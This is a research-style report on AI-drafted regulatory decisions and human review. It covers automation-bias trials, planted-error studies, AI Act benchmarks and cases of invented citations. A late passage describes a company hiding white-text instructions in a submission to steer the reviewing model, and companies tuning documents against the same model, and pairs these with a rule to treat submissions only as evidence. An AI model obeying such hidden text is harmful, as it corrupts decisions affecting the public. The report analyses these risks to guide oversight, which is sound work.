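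Even these tests can miss a reviewer who has AI do the review. McClune mentions a report that several contractors whom OpenAI paid to grade its models' answers lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. An official under time pressure could similarly ask a chatbot to check the draft. This might even improve the comparison of 60 statements with their sources, as long as she looks at the discrepancies herself. But if the chatbot also wrote her provisional view, the authority's records would look perfect even though no human had examined the case. The EDPS describes a proposal by Laux to require organisations to disclose whether their human oversight itself relies on AI.

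## Do reviewers catch the errors in machine-prepared work?

Reviewers catch many errors in machine-prepared work, but experiments so far suggest they also miss many. Nobody seems to have run the experiment a regulator most needs, in which officials review long draft decisions with a known number of mistakes. The nearest evidence comes from hiring, medicine and the courts. Not all of it supports the fear of automation bias, because people also quite often ignore correct advice from a machine.

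### Advice from an algorithm

In 2022, Ben Green argued that governments relied on human oversight without knowing whether it worked. Wilson and colleagues quote his criticism that this reliance rests on "an uninterrogated assumption" about people's ability to oversee algorithms. Green also feared that having a human reviewer would help agencies justify adopting flawed systems and avoid blame for the harm. He wrote this before ChatGPT existed, and researchers have since tested the assumption several times, with mixed results.

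Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, showed people a prediction of a teacher's performance along with evidence that contradicted it. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. Participants didn't follow the algorithm more than the expert. In a second experiment, participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, but again the source made no significant difference. A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, found no automation bias either.

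This is only moderately good news, because people who trust algorithms and experts equally may trust both too much. A regulator needs its officials to find mistakes, whether they come from an algorithm or an expert.

A larger study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, comes from Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre and a Spanish university. They had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums against the clock or decided how much borrowed money to pay back, so the researchers could pay the professionals according to how well their chosen applicants had performed. About a third of the professionals decided alone, another third had a "fair" AI that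 ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals relied equally on both systems, but not heavily. Even when the AI rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore see aversion to algorithms here rather than automation bias. But the generic AI still changed the outcomes. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and, despite the warning, turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. An official could similarly reject many drafts and still adopt the bias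 in the rest.

In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, some complained that they never learned whether their decisions were right, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Officials at a regulator have a similar problem, because they usually learn that an order was wrong only if someone challenges it.

The setting is otherwise fairly different from a regulator's. The professionals saw a small table of grades, with no file and no written reasons, and could choose the other applicant with one click. An official who disagrees with a complete draft order has to rewrite it. That extra effort probably matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI system when the correction took extra effort, or when they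 had a favourable view of AI. So the low adherence in the hiring experiment may not carry over to long drafts.

Wilson and colleagues also summarise a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. On average, the human and the AI together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Working together tended to worsen results in decision tasks and improve them in tasks that involved creating something. It also tended to worsen results where the AI was better than the human and improve them where it wasn't. An official with an excellent model can do worse than the model alone and still do much better than she did without it, so Wilson and colleagues' inference that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes doesn't follow. But the finding is still a problem for anyone who defends human review purely as a way to improve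 accuracy, because reviewing a good enough model's decisions could make them less accurate.

### Doctors, judges and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes what is probably the closest test so far. In this 2025 trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The researchers gave half of the doctors the recommendations unchanged and gave the other half a set with deliberate errors in three of the six.

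Doctors given unchanged recommendations made the correct top diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given the flawed set. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, accuracy in those cases was about 29 percentage points lower. A broader score for the quality of the doctors' reasoning was also lower, at 73.3% compared with 84.9%. The trial didn't report how many of the errors the doctors noticed, so these figures are not a detection rate. They show that the doctors anchored on the AI's conclusions, because they had the facts of each case and were free to ignore the AI.

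All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on language models that included critically evaluating the models' output. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, but the course clearly wasn't enough. This supports Laux and Ruschemeier's doubts about relying on awareness alone.

A doctor with a written recommendation and a duty to the patient is much more like a reviewing official than a recruiter with a table of grades is. But the trial's cases were short, whereas an official may have 3,000 documents to deal with. The trial also used far more errors than a good tool would make. Reviewers have a reason to stay alert when every second case contains an error, so officials could easily do worse when only one case in fifty does.

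*For the record*, a review of speech technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports a much more favourable result. Human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. The task was easier than an official's, because the clinician had usually said the words herself and could remember what she meant. *For the record* adds that omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. In the recruitment case, that would be the annex with the missing logs.

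The largest trial in a legal setting had no planted errors. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026) built an assistant called JudgeGPT with Pakistan's judiciary and randomly divided 1,559 judges in 118 courts into three groups. The first group got the assistant and training on how to use it, the second got the assistant and general training on technology and law, and the third got only the general training.

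According to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*, judges asked the assistant to evaluate a decision or draft reasoning on its own in only about a fifth of their requests. Specific training made judges more likely to decide the case themselves and use AI only to write up their reasons, and most of the productivity gains disappeared without that training. A trial court is institutionally very close to a regulator. But a smaller backlog doesn't show that the rulings were correct, and the trained judges weren't using AI to prepare the whole decision.

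Some errors do get through. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* covers mistakes by US judges themselves. We can't calculate from these cases what share of errors reviewers catch, because nobody counts the fabricated citations that a lawyer or judge deleted in time.

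### Time saved

AI writes a draft within minutes, but the time saved depends on how long the editing takes. The best evidence is about doctors' replies to patients' messages. A team at Dartmouth compared AI drafts with doctors' real replies, using 146,000 conversations with 10,105 patients. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports the team's conclusion that doctors may spend longer correcting a draft than writing the reply themselves.

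*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted messages from 2023 to 2025. In real use, clinicians seldom adopted the drafting function, and they nearly always had to edit the text. Measured time savings were inconsistent, even though many clinicians felt less burdened. An authority that wants to know whether AI drafting saves time should therefore measure the time taken, since a staff survey could easily overstate the savings.

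AI can save little time on a message to a patient because the message is short. It can save more on an order with 60 statements, but the order also takes much longer to check.

*Governments Are Using AI to Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that British officials used an AI tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses about the water sector into themes. According to the government's figures, this took about two hours, and experts then spent 22 hours on checks. The checks averaged 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts must have checked the themes or a sample. This seems fine for an overview of public opinion, but it would not be a review of 50,000 decisions.

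### What helps

Forming a view first has the best support. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) is mainly about AI systems that check software for security holes, but it also summarises research showing that people over-rely on AI less when they are asked to decide before seeing its recommendation. That is why the official in the recruitment case writes a provisional view before she opens the draft.

She may then be too attached to her own view. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, lists experiments in which judges and jurors showed confirmation bias and anchoring without any AI. So her own view partly replaces the draft as an anchor. That still seems worthwhile, because her mistakes and the draft's will often be in different places, and wherever her view differs from the draft, she knows to look again.

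Explanations of an AI's output can increase over-reliance on it, according to *Trusting the Tool*, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the exact line of a log makes checking easy, but an official can verify a paragraph on why three months is a fair deadline only by thinking about the deadline herself. Links also don't help reviewers notice what the draft leaves out. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) tries to address this by pointing reviewers to omissions as well as unsupported claims in summaries of witness testimony.

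Labelling a draft as AI-written also changes what reviewers do. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that the number of edits experts made to a text depended on whether they believed a human or an AI had written it. It also cites an experiment with German theses in which evaluators preferred texts labelled "human" even when the label was false. A label might therefore make officials more suspicious, but they could respond by editing the style and still leave a wrong date uncorrected.

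Researchers plant errors mainly to measure how well reviewers catch them. It is less clear whether planted errors also make reviewers more careful in ordinary work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an indirect reason to think they do, noting that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. An authority could therefore give new reviewers several flawed drafts in their first week, before they get used to good ones.

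The authority could also compare different designs for oversight, as Langer and colleagues suggest. Half of the officials would write a provisional view before reading the draft, and half would go straight to the draft, with the same errors planted for both groups. Even with only 20 officials and 10 drafts, the authority would learn more about its own work than it would from another study of doctors.

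Other remedies are still being tested. Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is a planned trial with 50 participants that was still recruiting in March 2026. Doctors will see the model's general accuracy and a colour showing its confidence in each case. If the colours are reliable, they could help an official find the weakest statements, but she might also stop reading those marked as high-confidence.

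### AI as a second reviewer

An authority could have another AI system check the draft before the official sees it, but test results for this are uneven. *Who Checks the Citations?* tested five models on 1,300 short legal excerpts with injected errors. GPT-5, the best of them, found 84.4% of the errors when it could look things up. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 55%. If both figures were calculated in the same way, about six in ten of its alarms were false. Officials who get that many false alarms may start to ignore them. All the models also struggled with subtle errors.

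*Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) reported worse results. The researchers put errors into a table of data from published studies and had a language model review it. The model marked nine of ten wrong publication dates as correct and missed two swapped columns. It flagged one of the four random passages they had inserted, and for two of the other three it cited page numbers where the text supposedly appeared.

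Both tests used models that are now at least a year old. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) tested eight newer models as judges, giving them a lawyer's submission with a planted error, along with the correct record. They adopted the error in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%), but explicitly corrected it in 9% of rulings, or 25% when the instructions said this was their duty. The correction rates for Claude Opus 5 were much higher, at 53% and 84%.

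The difference between the two measures matters to a regulator because a model that avoids an error without reporting it can write a good order but is of little use to the official as a second reviewer. Memory may also partly explain the low adoption rate, since the models might have recalled the real cases instead of checking the record.

### How many errors would survive?

The draft order in the recruitment case has 60 checkable statements. Suppose each has a 5% chance of being wrong and the official catches 70% of the errors. These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the errors and the official's chances of catching them are all independent.

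The draft then contains an average of three errors, of which 0.9 remain after the review. Each of the 60 statements has a 1.5% chance of being wrong and missed by the reviewer, so the chance that at least one error remains is 1 − 0.985^60, or about 60%. If she catches 95% of errors, an average of 0.15 remain and the chance falls to about 14%. She would have to catch more than 98% to bring it below 5%.

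There are no measured rates for regulatory orders, but two figures from medicine can serve as rough substitutes. The 88% reduction in speech-recognition errors can serve as an optimistic detection rate. For the error rate, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites an evaluation by Asgari and colleagues in which 1.47% of 12,999 sentences in AI-written clinical notes contained something with no basis in the original data.

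| Statements that are wrong | Errors the official catches | Errors expected to survive | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 0.90 | 60% |
| 5% | 88% | 0.36 | 30% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.15 | 14% |
| 1.47% | 70% | 0.26 | 23% |
| 1.47% | 88% | 0.11 | 10% |

Even in the last row, about one order in ten goes out with a false statement. Many of these errors would be harmless, such as a wrong page number. But Asgari and colleagues considered 44% of the invented content in the clinical notes serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

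The table is also too optimistic because it does not count omissions. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 evaluation in which 2 of 100 AI-written clinical summaries contained invented content, but 25 left something out.

If a second official also catches 70% of errors, and the two miss errors independently, the surviving errors in the first row fall from 0.9 to 0.27, and the chance that at least one survives falls to about 24%. Suppose instead that 20% of the errors are so well hidden that neither official would find them, and each catches 87.5% of the rest. Each still catches 70% overall, but together they leave 0.64 errors, and the chance that at least one survives is 47%. A second reviewer is therefore more useful if she works differently from the first, for example by starting with the company's reply instead of the draft.

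The errors in the draft may not be independent either. If the model misreads the format of the logs, ten statements could be wrong for the same reason. For the same average number of errors, more orders would be free of errors, and the bad ones would contain more. The official would also be more likely to catch them, because finding one of the ten would lead her to the others.

Human-prepared drafts also contain errors, so the fair comparison is between AI and human drafts. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians who rated summaries of simulated patient records found 11 inaccuracies in the AI's summaries and 12 in their colleagues'. Despite the similar counts, they gave the AI's summary the higher overall rating in only 25 of 70 cases. If a human case handler also got 5% of 60 statements wrong and the reviewer caught 70% of those errors, an average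 of 0.9 errors would remain, the same as with the AI's draft.

Human decisions also vary a lot. *Man and machine* cites studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme differences between judges, even though the cases had been assigned at random. But if all of an authority's case handlers use the same model, its mistake can appear in every order the authority issues, whereas a mistake that one handler tends to make affects only her own cases.

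## Can current AI tools prepare a regulatory decision reliably?

AI tools do well in tests of several steps of a regulatory decision, but nobody seems to have tested one on a whole decision. Most of the tests used models from 2025 or earlier. The best models of late 2026 are much stronger, so a poor score in an older test doesn't mean that today's models would fail it.

### Finding the case and the evidence

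*Automated Call for Action* (Jurkevicius and Hsu, 2026), a paper from the University of Amsterdam, describes a prototype built around a real enforcement problem. A Dutch environmental service supervises two coke plants of Tata Steel, which reported 707 unusual incidents, such as leaks, in 2025. Inspectors must decide which incidents warrant investigation.

The prototype first estimates where the wind carried an emission and collects air quality readings and residents' complaints along that path. It then searches 42 permit conditions for those that might apply. Finally, a language model writes a report on each incident and a summary of the whole period, which recommends whether to open a formal investigation. The researchers tested it on the 74 incidents of March 2025, mainly with OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

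With a standard search method, 58.1% of the reports cited a condition that applied only to the other plant. After the researchers labelled each condition with its plant and moved the wrong plant's conditions to the bottom of the list, no reports did. In the recruitment case, a similar mistake would be to apply a deployer's duty to the provider. Two of the study's general quality scores hardly differed between the good and bad versions, so an authority that relied on such scores would have missed the problem.

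A second AI model found that, even in the best version's reports, the retrieved permit conditions supported only about 65% of the claims in the legal sections. That figure is probably too low, because those sections also mention measurements, which no permit condition could support. When the second model checked the whole report against both the permit conditions and the incident data, the figure was 83%.

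The recommendations were unstable. GPT-5-mini recommended an investigation, while GPT-5.1 classed the same period as inconclusive. Each wrote only one summary, so the difference may be chance. With the air quality readings removed, GPT-5.1 recommended an investigation in two runs out of three. Missing data can be a good reason to investigate, but an official needs to know whether a recommendation is based on that or on a sign of a breach. Removing the complaints changed almost nothing. A tool that gave complaints so little weight could easily overlook the older applicants whose complaints started the recruitment case.

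Jurkevicius and Hsu did not test whether the recommendations matched the authority's decisions, because they found no public record of which incidents the inspectors had considered worth investigating. They also describe the prototype as a screening aid, not as a way to establish breaches.

### Summarising what people said

An authority has to hear the company before it issues an order, which includes reading the company's reply. The closest field evidence on AI doing this kind of reading comes from the UK, where the interior ministry piloted two AI tools for asylum decisions between May and December 2024. One summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more, and the other searches the ministry's information on countries of origin.

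According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), decision-makers with the summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing transcripts than a comparison group. The search tool saved 37 minutes per case. The participants logged these times themselves. Quality checks on a sample of decisions gave similar results with and without the tools.

However, specialists had read every summary before the pilot and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The decision-makers therefore never received the summaries most likely to mislead them, and the finding on quality can't show what would have happened if they had. Some users also criticised the lack of references showing where in the transcript each point came from. Of those surveyed, 23% were not fully confident in the information.

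*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing led by a campaigner from the Open Rights Group, reports that both tools were in use by June 2026 and argues that they could be unlawful. The summaries come from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024. The public sector can evidently be two years behind the best models, so old test results may describe the tools officials have fairly well.

In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the responsible minister, Norris (2026), said that decision-makers must read all the evidence in a claim. If they do, a summary can save time only by orienting them or refreshing their memory, which is how some users in the pilot described it. If they don't, part of the 23 minutes saved comes from leaving evidence unread. The evaluation can't distinguish between these two explanations.

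### Knowing the law

The best test of legal knowledge concerns the AI Act itself. For *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold wrote 110 open questions and listed up to five points that a correct answer to each must contain. Their company, regenold, funded the work. Between May and August 2026, they used the questions to compare five purpose-built assistants with three off-the-shelf systems. GPT-5.4 graded the answers, and a human reviewer agreed with all 50 gradings in a sample.

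| System | Answers with every required point | Expected provisions cited, down to the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Ansvar AI | 90.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with retrieved excerpts | 89.4% | 90.5% |
| Pharos Labs | 89.1% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search | 89.1% | 89.7% |
| Antifragile AI | 81.2% | 70.8% |
| Anonymous company | 80.6% | 67.7% |
| Undisclosed search-based model from early 2025 | 70.9% | 53.6% |
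| Anonymous university lab | 62.7% | 66.0% |

Only Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI beat all three off-the-shelf systems on the overall score, which rewards short and fast answers as well as correct ones. On correctness alone, GPT-5.5 with a basic search tool did about as well as those two, so an authority may not need a specialised product to get accurate answers.

The best systems still missed something in about one question out of ten, though not every miss was a mistake. Systems most often failed the question of whether a tool that structures or deduplicates data for a use listed in Annex III is high-risk. The graders wanted a clear "no", but nearly every system answered "not necessarily". That is arguably the better answer, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Virgolin and colleagues concede that this criterion may partly reflect the annotator's preference.

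They consider another failure more objective. It concerns a contractor that licenses an AI system, adapts it and puts it into service under its own brand. Most answers left out part of what the contractor should read. The best system's answer, for example, included a provider's duties but not a deployer's. An authority that adapts its own drafting software could get the same incomplete advice.

Almost every answer sounded professional, including those of the weakest assistant, which got more than a third of the questions wrong. An official therefore can't judge the quality of a draft by its style.

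The benchmark doesn't count false statements that a system adds to an otherwise correct answer, although such a statement could end up in an order. It also tests knowledge of the Act as it stood on 1 May 2026. The amendments took effect while the competition was still running, so a system could have lost points for correctly giving the new deadlines.

*An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for 12 online tools that firms use to find out which duties they have. Many of the tools left out important obligations or gave vague advice. But only two use AI, and most of the others are questionnaires with fixed rules, so the study is weak evidence about language models.

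### Judging whether a company complies

In the recruitment case, the authority has to read the company's documentation and decide whether it meets the Act's standards. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on this task in *AIReg-Bench*, using 120 excerpts of technical documentation about fictional high-risk systems, including hiring software. Each excerpt concerned a single article of the Act, such as the one on data quality. Six people with legal training rated how likely each system was to comply on a scale from 1 to 5, with three ratings per excerpt.

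Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median rating in 113 of the 120 cases, and GPT-5 did about as well. However, one point can be the difference between an open question and a probable breach. Some other models were too lenient. OpenAI's small o3 mini model gave a rating above the experts' median in 54.2% of cases and below it in only 1.7%. Telling GPT-4o to be harsh and critical reduced its leniency but made its ratings less accurate overall.

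The experts agreed only moderately. For one credit scoring system, two gave the highest rating and the third gave the lowest. They disagreed most about the article on data quality, which is also the main issue in the recruitment case. When lawyers differ this much, a model that matches their median predicts what a typical lawyer would say, which may be wrong.

All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and no results for late-2026 models seem to be public. Newer models would probably score higher, but the disagreement among the experts limits what a higher score could prove.

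### Choosing a measure that fits earlier cases

An authority should treat similar breaches alike, which is hard if nobody remembers the earlier ones. *LLM-based IR-system for Bank Supervisors* (Aarab, 2025) describes a search system for this purpose at the European Central Bank. The system contains about 7,000 findings from investigations of the models banks use to calculate how much capital they need. When supervisors draft a decision about a new finding, the system shows them similar old findings and the measures that followed.

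The system first selects old findings that concern overlapping articles of banking law. It then ranks them by shared words and, with a small language model, by similarity of meaning. It scored 0.93 for putting a relevant finding near the top, where 1 means that a relevant finding always comes first and 0.5 would result if it always came second. Much of this score came from the legal filter, since a random order scored 0.63 after filtering and 0.11 without it. Experts checked the results by hand for only seven findings, for which the score was 0.82.

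The system retrieves old measures but doesn't propose new ones. Aarab suggests that a generative model could do that, but warns that it would need thorough validation. The approach also depends on the earlier measures being good. If supervisors had been too lenient for years, the system would help them stay lenient. An authority that starts enforcing the high-risk rules in December 2027 won't have any earlier cases to search.

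### Invented sources in official documents

In February 2025, the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø opened a consultation on a new structure for its schools and kindergartens. Some of the research cited in the background report did not exist. The municipality admitted that its staff had used AI, and it stopped the consultation.

PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025), which the municipality commissioned, found that staff had been left to check their own work. Managers reviewed the report too superficially to notice the false sources. The municipality had guidelines on AI but had not trained anyone to use it. Digi.no's *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø* reports that the director of the responsible department left her post.

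PwC found no sign that the invented sources had affected the proposal, because the municipal council had already decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer and larger schools. This is only partly reassuring, because if the conclusion was fixed in advance, the research chapter didn't explain why the municipality had reached it. In a binding decision under EU law, failing to give the actual reasons would be a defect even if every source were real.

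iTromsø (2026), the local newspaper that broke the story, later obtained hundreds of pages of chat logs, which it says show poor control over the use of ChatGPT. It first had to establish, through a series of complaints, that Norway's freedom of information law covers such logs. Other authorities should expect requests for their own chat logs.

The Tromsø report was a proposal, but in March 2025 an Indian tax officer issued a binding assessment against a company, KMG Wires, that relied on three court rulings. According to Bar & Bench's *Bombay High Court pulls up tax officer*, the demand was for 27.91 crore (about 279 million) rupees, and the judges found that the rulings "do not exist at all". A case note, *KMG Wires Pvt. Ltd. v. NFAC (Bom)(HC)*, records that the tax department also admitted the officer had not considered a supplier's reply. The court quashed the assessment in October 2025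 and sent the matter back for a new hearing.

An official had adopted this assessment, so the formal human step had taken place. The overlooked reply may well have been the more serious mistake, since it could have changed the amount. But it is much easier to prove that a ruling is missing than that a reply was overlooked, and the missing ruling gave the company a strong argument that nobody had examined the case.

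### Errors that better models should remove

Invented rulings are the easiest errors to eliminate, because ordinary software can look up every citation in a database and block a draft that contains one it can't find. Detecting a real judgment that doesn't support the sentence that cites it is harder, but stronger models are already better at this kind of check. In the test of planted legal errors described earlier, Claude Opus 5 corrected far more of them than the average model did.

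AI tools are also missing fewer provisions. In the AI Act benchmark, the search-based model from early 2025 answered 71% of the questions fully, while GPT-5.5 with web search, released about a year later, answered 89%. Leniency seems fixable too. In AIReg-Bench, GPT-4o's average rating was nearly half a point higher than the experts', but GPT-5's was almost the same as theirs.

Some errors can be fixed without a better model, though. In the Dutch study, the labels eliminated the wrong-plant citations, and the smaller GPT-5-mini then wrote reports about as good as GPT-5.1's. An authority may gain more from recording which rules apply to which firm than from buying the newest model and giving it a disorganised file.

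### Problems that better models may not solve

Even a model that reads a file perfectly depends on what the company put in it. AIReg-Bench illustrates this unintentionally, because a cheap model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote all 120 excerpts, and legal experts typically found them likely to be realistic. The researchers could steer the text towards compliance or breach. A company could similarly produce convincing documentation for software that doesn't work as described. Micklitz and Sartor warn that somebody has to verify the documents, and this applies whichever model reads them.

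Stronger AI can help with part of this. It could compare the documentation with the logs and point out contradictions, or run thousands of invented applicants through the ranking software to see how the software treats older applicants. The authority would first have to get access to the software and confirm that the version it tests is the one employers use.

The Dutch system could not determine whether the plants had broken their emission limits, because the limits apply at the source and the public monitors measure the surrounding air. Data from the source wasn't available before an inspection. All three GPT models usefully flagged the missing data, but someone still had to collect it. When AI prepares the whole decision from a closed file, it may complete the order when another inspection is needed.

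Discretionary choices such as the deadline raise a different problem, because there is no single correct answer to check them against. Better models could set out the options more clearly, but which option is fair remains a judgment that the authority has to answer for.

The last problem gets worse if companies know that AI will read their submissions. A company could hide a sentence in white text in an annex, telling the model to treat the logs as complete. The official wouldn't see it, but the model would process it. Authorities can strip out hidden text and instruct the model to treat everything in a submission as evidence, never as an instruction. Newer models may resist crude attempts, but attackers can also use newer models to write subtler instructions.

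A company can also influence the model without a hidden instruction. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could adjust their documentation to get a favourable assessment. If the authority uses a commercial model, the company can buy access to the same one and rewrite its reply until the model finds no breach. Lawyers have always written to persuade officials, but they can't repeatedly test their drafts on the official beforehand.

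Untruthful documents and uncollected evidence also mislead human case handlers, and officials disagree about deadlines, so these problems don't automatically justify preferring a human draft. But a higher benchmark score isn't a reason to dismiss them.

### A convincing test

The most convincing test would be a blind comparison of AI drafts and staff drafts on closed cases. An authority would give the AI system the file as it stood before anyone wrote the decision. Experienced officials and outside lawyers would then grade both drafts without knowing which was which. They would count false statements, overlooked evidence and unanswered objections, and say which measure they would have chosen. Both drafts would need to be in the same format, because graders might otherwise recognise the AI draft by its style.

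The test should include decisions that courts later annulled, because in those cases an independent body has identified a mistake. But comparing the AI's drafts only with the original ones would favour the AI, even if it were no more reliable overall, because the authority would have picked those cases for the staff's mistakes. Other officials who don't know the judgment should therefore write new drafts from the same files for comparison. The test also needs files that the authority closed without finding a breach, because otherwise a system that always finds one would do well.

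Published decisions are also less reliable as tests, because the model may have been trained on the decision and even on the judgment annulling it. Unpublished files are safer, as are cases decided after the model's training ended. To test whether the model can be manipulated, the authority could add hidden instructions to some files and false documents to others.

If 20% of staff drafts and 10% of AI drafts contained a serious error, such a test would need roughly 200 drafts of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Even if none of 200 AI drafts contained an invented citation, the true rate could be about 1.5%. Few authorities have that many comparable files, so several would have to pool theirs.

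The authority should also have officials review some of the drafts under normal working conditions before the graders see them. An AI draft with slightly more errors could still lead to a better order if its errors are easier to find. There are no orders under the high-risk rules yet, so the test could use closed competition, product safety and data protection cases instead.
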